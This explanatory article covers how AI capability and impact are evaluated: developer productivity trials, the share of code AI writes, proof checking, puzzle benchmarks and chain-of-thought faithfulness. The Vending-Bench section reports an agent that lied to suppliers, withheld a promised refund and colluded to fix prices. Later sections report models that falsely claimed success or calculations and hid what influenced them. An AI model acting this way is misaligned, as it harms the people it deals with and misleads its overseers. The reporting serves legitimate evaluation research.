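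The models may still have been able to program. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for the same projects, but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules, so a developer would still have had to finish the work. For similar reasons, maintainers have rejected many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

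The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers reported their own times, although the recordings allowed some checking. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

### Why the follow-up was harder

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish a speed-up.

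METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that the trial missed much of the effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users didn't take part. Of the participants, 30 to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people from joining too. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

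As AI becomes more useful, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it, so trials that compare work with and without it become more likely to understate its benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the tasks and developers missing from the trial. Using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data.

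Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again depend on people's perceptions of their own work. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made people 3 times as fast but raised the value of what they produced only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra work that isn't worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

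### Scientists and their backlogs

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

These answers are compatible. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month and its scientists think of four. If AI helps them think of eight, they have become more productive at that stage, but the laboratory still tests only four and the backlog grows by four a month. Hall describes the same imbalance in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, an article on the study. More laboratory capacity would turn the saved hours into results even if the AI didn't improve.

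The survey can't show whether the extra hypotheses are strong enough to give a laboratory better ideas to choose from, or so weak that they are a burden. Respondents also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output and leaning towards safer questions.

The seven hours is the scientists' own estimate of the time they saved, and developers in METR's study thought they had saved time when they hadn't. The scientists may still be right, since they do different work and had newer models. But without a comparison group, the figure is better evidence that scientists find AI useful than of how much faster they work. Researchers at Google, which sells AI, led the study of scientists.

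### What a share of code measures

According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers contributed on average over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

An AI can come to write 90% of a team's code in very different ways. Suppose the team used to write 10,000 lines a day by hand. The AI's share reaches 90% if it writes 9,000 of those lines instead of people, but also if people still write 10,000 and the AI adds 90,000 that nobody would have written before. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, produce nearly all the machine code that computers run, and nobody concludes that a compiler can do a programmer's job.

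The share also depends on which work one counts, since an engineer who decides what to build and checks the result may write no code at all. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports another estimate by Anthropic, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

The volume of code is more informative, but a model of research work is needed to interpret it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher with whom some colleagues disagree on this, worked through Anthropic's earlier report of an eightfold increase. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is

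Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises M times and other work stays the same, output rises M^β times. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If Kwa halves or doubles that substitutability, the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91. But this stability depends on using the figure of 8. With the newer figure of 45, the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12.2. The low end is hard to believe, because it would require engineers to produce about 550 times as much code per hour, but the estimate is still much less certain than before.

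New lines of code may also be worth less than old ones. In METR's first trial, developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they had access. They also took longer, so counting lines would have shown a productivity gain even though the developers were slower. Kwa adds that people at METR now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Allowing for such things, Kwa's central estimate for the eightfold increase was that researchers produced about 2.5 times as much.

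Instead of counting lines of code, Epoch AI has tried asking three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex project. By these estimates, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of working days. The measure corrects for wordy code better than for useless code, since a tool that nobody needs can still take days to build.

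An outside estimate is much lower than 45. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

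A doubling of the pace of progress is compatible with a 45-fold increase in code, because progress also depends on computing power, experiments and judgement. But METR's figure relies on benchmarks, mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it can't be used as an independent check on them. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors.

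### Tests scored in money

Some tests measure impact directly by giving an agent a business to run. Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, has the agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is its net worth at the end. Because the agent works alone, the score doesn't reflect whether people would adopt it or how much they would correct its work.

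An agent's balance still doesn't show how it earned the money, and an average balance doesn't show whether the profit was steady or came from a few lucky runs. In the first version, from 2025, the best models made a profit on average, but some of their runs collapsed. In the logs, agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders and, in one case, tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the second version by turning $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Andon Labs read the logs and found that the agent had promised a customer a refund and never paid it, and had lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a variant with competing machines, the agent arranged with its rivals to fix prices.

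A few unpaid refunds probably added little to the balance, but lies to suppliers could have lowered the cost of everything the agent sold. The model showed skill at planning and bargaining, but its score overstates how well it would run a real shop, since real customers complain and price-fixing is illegal.

### The case for impact measures

Supporters of impact measures point out that impact can be measured in natural units, such as hours and dollars, while benchmark points have no such unit. Saving two hours is twice as good as saving one, but a model that scores 40% on a benchmark isn't twice as able as one that scores 20%, because the scores depend on which tasks the designer chose. A ten-point gain may mean that a model became much better in general, or that it picked up one skill that many of the tasks required.

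This is a good reason not to read much into the slope of a benchmark chart, and for a firm to care more about hours saved than scores when it decides whether to buy a system. But hours saved measure impact, not ability, since the invented firm doubled them with the same model.

Impact may also lag behind ability and so understate it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Almost none of this is evidence about what AI can do, because construction adds to GDP whether or not the finished data centre does anything useful. Higher productivity would be better evidence, but Furman describes the signs of it as "debatable and not large".

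Most firms have barely started using AI, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds only small effects on productivity so far and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In July, Furman said that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said most hadn't adopted it on any scale, and others had temporarily become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve.

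An average over all these firms can hide large gains at some of them. Suppose that, among firms of equal size, 10% become 10% more productive, 20% become 3% less productive and the rest don't change. Overall productivity rises by 1% − 0.6% = 0.4%, which is easy to miss among the other things that affect an economy. Furman thinks that firms use only a small part of what current models can do, and that productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

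The weakness of the J-curve argument is that it can be used to explain away any disappointing figure. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov interprets the data less favourably, calculating that American firms were producing less with the same workers and equipment in 2026. Following individual firms would provide better evidence. If Furman is right, the firms that have used AI longest should become more productive than similar firms that started later.

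Evaluators can also learn about ability from impact by keeping the people and tasks the same and changing only the model. METR's second trial had problems because developers refused to work without AI. A trial could instead randomly assign developers this year's model or last year's, so that all of them could use AI. It wouldn't show how much AI helps overall, but adoption or task selection could not easily explain a difference in the developers' speed.

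## Whether the steps of a solution are valid

Test scores, fluent answers and business results don't show how a system reached its answer. Evaluators can check its steps most easily in mathematics and logic puzzles, where people mostly agree about what follows from what.

Suppose a model has to find the largest number C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) whenever a and b are positive. It tries a = b = 1, gets 2 ≥ C, and answers that C is 2. The answer is correct, but the trial shows only that C can't be more than 2. To show that 2 always works, the model also needs an argument, such as expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab). A grader who checks only the final answer would give the same score to a model that gave this argument and one that stopped after the trial.

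### How evaluators mark steps

A step is valid if it follows from the problem, from earlier steps or from established results. An evaluator can mark every step, look only for the first error, or give the whole solution a single verdict. The usual standard for a single verdict is *overall correctness*, which requires a correct answer and no faulty steps.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks a checker for the number of the earliest wrong step in a solution, or −1 if every step is right. It asks only for the first error because graders could reasonably disagree about whether to accept later steps that depend on it. For example, if a solver writes 12 × 5 = 50 and then 120 + 50 = 170, the addition is correct but the total is wrong because of the 50. Miscalculations, invalid deductions and missing justifications all count as errors. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous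 AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 cases, mostly from competition problems, in which people have marked where the errors are.

A checker's score on ProcessBench combines its accuracy a on flawed solutions with its accuracy b on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1. Its plain average would be 50%, but its F1 is zero.

### Training a model to check steps

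Developers first wanted step checkers for training. A *reward model* is a model that scores another model's work, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes two types. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right:

p = ORM(q, x)

Its training data is cheap, because a program can label each solution by comparing the answer with the key. A process reward model estimates the probability that step xₜ is right, given the question and the steps before it:

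pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

To train it, developers need a label for every step. Training with such labels is called *process supervision*.

Developers often multiply the step probabilities to get a single score for the solution. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, so a long solution can score badly even when no step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step probability as the score would give 0.98. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step with a probability below 0.5 as the first error.

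*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome labels were enough to get final answers right and needed less labelling, but getting the steps right required step labels or something that approximated them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared reward models trained on the same solutions with different labels. Those trained on step labels did clearly better at every amount of data. A larger reward model, not people, supplied the step labels in this comparison. Lightman and colleagues also warn that their mathematics problems may exaggerate how often a bad solution reaches the right answer.

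Step checkers trained this way didn't transfer well to harder problems. When ProcessBench came out, most of them did worse on it than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step.

Because step labels are expensive, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes doing without them. A model reads a solution, comments on its steps, and earns a reward if it correctly judges the outcome. The training encourages careful step checking because it should lead to better verdicts. The method depends on bad steps leading to bad outcomes. If two errors cancel, as in 12 × 15 = 120 + 50 = 180, a model that overlooks both still earns the reward.

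### Right answers without proofs in 2025

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often right answers came with sound steps. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new test problems written by olympiad medallists. Each asks for the best constant, as in the example with C, or for the correct sign between two expressions. One model judge checks the answer, and four others check the steps for conclusions drawn from a few trial values, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic mistakes. A solution is correct overall only if it passes all five checks.

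| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

The table does not reliably show which model was best, because the reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31% overall.

Most of Grok 3 mini's failures were missing arguments, like the one missing from the solution that stopped at a = b = 1, rather than false statements. It passed the arithmetic judge 91.0% of the time, but the judge for trial values only 24.0% and the judge for logical gaps only 19.5%. It was fair to mark the models down because they had been asked for rigorous steps, but IneqMath also makes guessing unusually easy, since trying a few values often reveals the best constant.

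The judges also made mistakes. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 80 solutions and report an average F1 of 0.93, but this includes the answer judge, which was perfect. The arithmetic judge agreed with people only 71% of the time. Multiplying the accuracies of the four step judges gives

0.91 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.71 ≈ 0.60

If those rates held for sound solutions and the judges erred independently, about 60% of sound solutions would pass. Grok 3 mini would then have scored about 43% if the steps behind all its correct answers had been sound. It scored 6%, so judging errors probably explain only part of the drop.

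Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, used human graders instead. Thirteen people, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then

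0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate could be higher, since two graders may overlook the same subtle error. Most disagreements arose because one of them had missed a mistake.

For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers compared the models' answers with their proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, so ranking them by answers alone would have hidden how much their proofs differed. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

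The drop was much smaller than on IneqMath, probably because both the problems and the marking differed. The human graders' guidelines allowed minor omissions, while IneqMath's judge only checks for gaps. The difference between answer and proof scores therefore depends on how much explanation the grader expects.

Comparing different competitions is less informative. In *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests graded only on final answers, while the best models scored just under 40% on the proofs at IMO 2025. Some of that difference is because the IMO problems are harder.

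### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In some puzzles a program can check every step. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A program that simulates the puzzle can confirm, for each move, that the disk was on top of its peg and was not placed on a smaller one.

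*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an error that such a check can catch. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were legal, but move 23 illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. The model made another 40 moves and then reported that all the disks had arrived.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used simulators of this kind to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 attempted the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles 25 times at each size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt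 didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

The simulators also checked the solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the right solution late, and on the hardest puzzles it never found one.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

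Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. Its first objection is that models had to print every move. At about 10 tokens per move, n disks need roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

so 12 disks fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens but 13 don't. Some models stopped early and explained that they were avoiding a long answer. Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all succeeded, although there were too few trials for a reliable rate.

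This objection holds for the largest puzzles but not for eight disks, whose solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that models chose to stop. In a revised version of their paper, which drops the puzzles with more than 12 disks, Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would normally leave an unfinished list of legal moves, so these early errors count against Lawsen's explanation.

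In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit, at seven or eight disks, for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

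Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was decisive. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. The original paper tested such cases and scored the models as failing. The revised version removes those cases, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

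Not every model of the time failed this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved it with the small boat that Apple had used for three pairs, and it also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

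#### Small errors in long solutions

Accuracy can also collapse without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t moves correctly with probability pᵗ. With p at 0.99, the model solves the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

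Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that models fail at long puzzles because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan, not because they can't make one. They tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a table matching words to numbers, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

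This would explain why the models Apple tested did no better when told the method, if they already knew it but made mistakes applying it. However, at a constant error rate, the first error should come at about the same point with 10 disks as with 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

If the problem is a small error rate, catching errors at each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a fresh call to a model, which saw only the current position. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. With a single rival answer, the correct one wins with probability

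pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks, while a lead of four gives 99%. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using a small model that didn't write long reasoning. People had decided how to split up the task, so the result is about the whole system and doesn't show that the model could plan the solution alone.

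Newer models still had limits in early 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But the formula pᵗ, which they use in the paper, predicts a steep drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

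A program enforces only the rules its author wrote into it. In Checker Jumping, another of these puzzles, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The validator that Utsho and colleagues print checks that the square in between is occupied, but it doesn't check the colour of the piece there. This flaw could only make scores too high, so it can't explain the collapse.

The Apple experiment showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 made illegal moves in long solutions, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model without tools or checks. It doesn't show that the models couldn't reason. Lawsen's program test doesn't settle the question either, because the standard program is widely available and the models may have remembered it.

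### Research-level proofs in 2026

The figures from IneqMath and the Open Proof Corpus describe models that newer ones have replaced. In early 2026, a benchmark called First Proof tested models on ten questions from mathematicians' own research that had no published answers. The mathematicians who set the questions graded the proofs. The best public models at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, failed nearly all the questions, usually giving a long, confidently worded proof.

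Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the graders' comments into four kinds of failure:

- The model cited a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- It relied on an important claim without proving it or citing a source.
- It solved an easier problem than the one set.
- It carried out each part correctly but never checked that the parts fitted together.

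Unproved claims are particularly hard for a step checker to judge. On one question the model called a false claim "a fundamental result" and then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong conclusion. A checker that accepted the claim as background knowledge would have accepted the rest. A checker that scores each step separately has similar trouble with parts that don't fit together, because no individual step looks wrong.

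Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs by an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found at least one important unproved claim in each. A tool that searched for phrases such as "standard argument", and used a model to judge the matches, caught only half of them. In the other four, Gemini applied real theorems or formulas in settings where they didn't hold, without any such phrase.

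First Proof covers only models from early 2026. AI produced some valid research proofs that year, such as the five solutions to Erdős's problems that Gilestro describes, but a list of successes doesn't show how often a correct conclusion comes with a valid proof.

### Proofs that a computer checks

When a research question has a yes-or-no answer, mathematicians want the proof. The answer alone is worth little, because anyone can guess it by tossing a coin.

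The strictest way to check a proof is to write it in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step against fixed rules. An author can't fill a gap by calling a claim a standard result. The claim needs its own checked proof, unless the author openly adds it as an assumption.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts programmatic checks with process reward models, which are trained to judge steps and can therefore be fooled. These checks need no labelled steps and don't estimate anything, but someone has to write the work in a form the program can read.

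In 2025 this was a serious obstacle. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. The best specialised model they considered wrote valid formal proofs for less than 19% of the full benchmark, though an agent that could make repeated attempts reached 50%.

Once the software accepts a formal proof, nobody has to estimate whether its steps are valid. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose the task is to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, but the formal statement leaves out the 2. The software would accept a valid proof of this weaker claim, even though the proof doesn't establish the original one. This is the same mistake as solving an easier problem in First Proof, and checking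 the steps can't reveal it.

The final proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed, what resources they used or how much human help the model had. An evaluator who wants to know how reliably a model finds proofs needs to see its other attempts. Faithfulness, meaning whether the written argument matches how the model found the result, is a separate question.

### Proof quality beyond correctness

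Two valid proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in how useful they are. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that measures some of these differences on 382 competition problems. It compares two models' proofs only if both are correct, because incorrect proofs are often short and elegant. A model judges which proofs are correct. In a sample of 200, 93.5% of its verdicts were right when checked against GPT-5.4, with people resolving the disagreements.

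The benchmark has five measures: how concise a proof is, how little calculation it needs, how easy its ideas are to follow, how varied a model's proofs of the same problem are, and whether the model can use a particular method on request. To measure conciseness, a model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument. The score is

C = (words in the original) / (words in the shortened version)

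so a proof of 900 words that shrinks to 300 scores 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and those with the least calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method. Most of the measures had only a weak correlation with accuracy, so a benchmark that marks proofs only as right or wrong would miss most of these differences.

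A higher score isn't always better. An expert may want a short proof and can easily fill in the missing steps, while a student may need all of them. Heavy calculation is tedious to read, but it can leave less room for a hidden gap. Petrov and colleagues therefore treat their measures mainly as a way to match a model to a reader. The exception is the measure of whether a model uses a requested method, where success is always better.

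## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model can write a valid solution that is unrelated to how it got the answer. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

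### Faithfulness and validity

A trace can be faithful to what produced the answer, valid in its steps, both or neither.

| | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model finds √0.64 by working out √64, and writes that it did | A model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, and writes that it did |
| **Unfaithful** | A model remembers that 12 × 15 is 180, then writes 120 + 60 = 180 as if it had calculated the answer | A model copies 180 from a hint, then writes 120 + 50 = 180 as if it had calculated the answer |

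A step checker can show whether the steps in a trace are correct, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether it did, because correcting the arithmetic in an unfaithful trace won't change how the model gets its answers.

### Looking inside the model

The square-root example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which researchers tried to follow the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. When Claude found √0.64, they could see it representing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, which matched its written reasoning.

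When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The school method is valid, so the explanation is wrong only about what Claude did.

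Claude gave that explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the 95. A trace written before the answer can be part of the calculation, but it may still be unfaithful. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

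Not finding a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the addition, because the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model and could have missed the calculation. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human work. Most researchers therefore test faithfulness without looking inside the model, by changing either the question or the trace.

### Planting a hint

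Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the first kind of test in 2023. They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that it changed the model's answers without appearing in the traces. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two sets of similar questions differ only in the biasing feature, and the answers differ but no trace mentions the feature, then the traces can't be the whole explanation of the answers.

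Young's own version works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A judge reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

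The faithfulness rate is then

(influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models that used a hint acknowledged it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with broader criteria, so the two studies don't show that models became more faithful.

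The share of traces rated faithful depends heavily on the judge. When the hint was an expert's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 53.9% of the influenced traces faithful, while a second system, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said", rated 97.3% faithful. Sonnet had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search accepted any mention of it. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds could therefore pass the phrase search but fail Sonnet's test. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second system and seventh under Sonnet. Young did not compare either system with human labels.

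The test can also misjudge the model. An unsure model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, and if it picks at random from the other three options, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time. Its trace would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. A model may also mention a planted hint because it recognises the hint as a test.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object more fundamentally that these tests treat an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. As Nwadike and colleagues summarise it, a hint that the trace never mentions may still affect the answer through the trace. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then determine the answer. The trace would be part of the cause even though it omits the opinion that prompted it. This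 is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but a reader still can't tell from the trace whether the professor swayed the model.

Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may also omit the hint because they are short.

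### Cutting and changing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and changed the trace. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and ran four tests:

- *Cutting.* They stopped the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is already settled after the first sentence, the rest probably didn't affect it.
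- *Adding a mistake.* They replaced one sentence with a faulty version and let the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrasing.* They had a model reword the trace, to see whether its exact wording carried hidden information.
- *Filler.* They replaced the trace with rows of dots, to see whether the model only needed more room to compute.

The model clearly used its trace to answer one question about television ownership. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population with at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model got 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

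Reasoning before answering changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could also rely heavily on its reasoning without benefiting much. On one set of logic questions, doing so raised its accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed it, so there was no sign that this model used the text for hidden computation or a private code.

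On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but they also suspect that it could often answer without reasoning. A model can therefore score as less faithful on this measure just by getting better at the task. A person who knows at once that 12 × 15 is 180 can still honestly explain why. Young's hint test, which measures something else, found almost no relationship between model size and faithfulness.

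The mistake test also fails when a model detects and corrects the planted mistake. The model then gives its original answer, so the test counts it as ignoring the trace even though it read the trace carefully.

Hint tests look for influences that the trace leaves out, while these tests check whether the answer depends on the trace. A model could fail a hint test but pass one of these by writing an argument that never mentions the professor and then relying on that argument. Lanham and colleagues accept that no such test can prove a trace faithful without independent access to the model's real process.

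### Do hard problems force reasoning into the open?

The science questions were easy enough that the model rarely needed its trace. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model has to rely more on its trace when problems are harder. A *forward pass*, the calculation that produces one token, runs through the model's layers once, so it has a fixed number of sequential steps. Some problems need more sequential steps as they get larger, such as following a trail of links (A leads to F, F leads to C, and so on) to its end, or searches of unbounded length. If a model solves a large enough problem of this kind, it must have used the text before the answer to do part of the work, because a single pass has too few steps.

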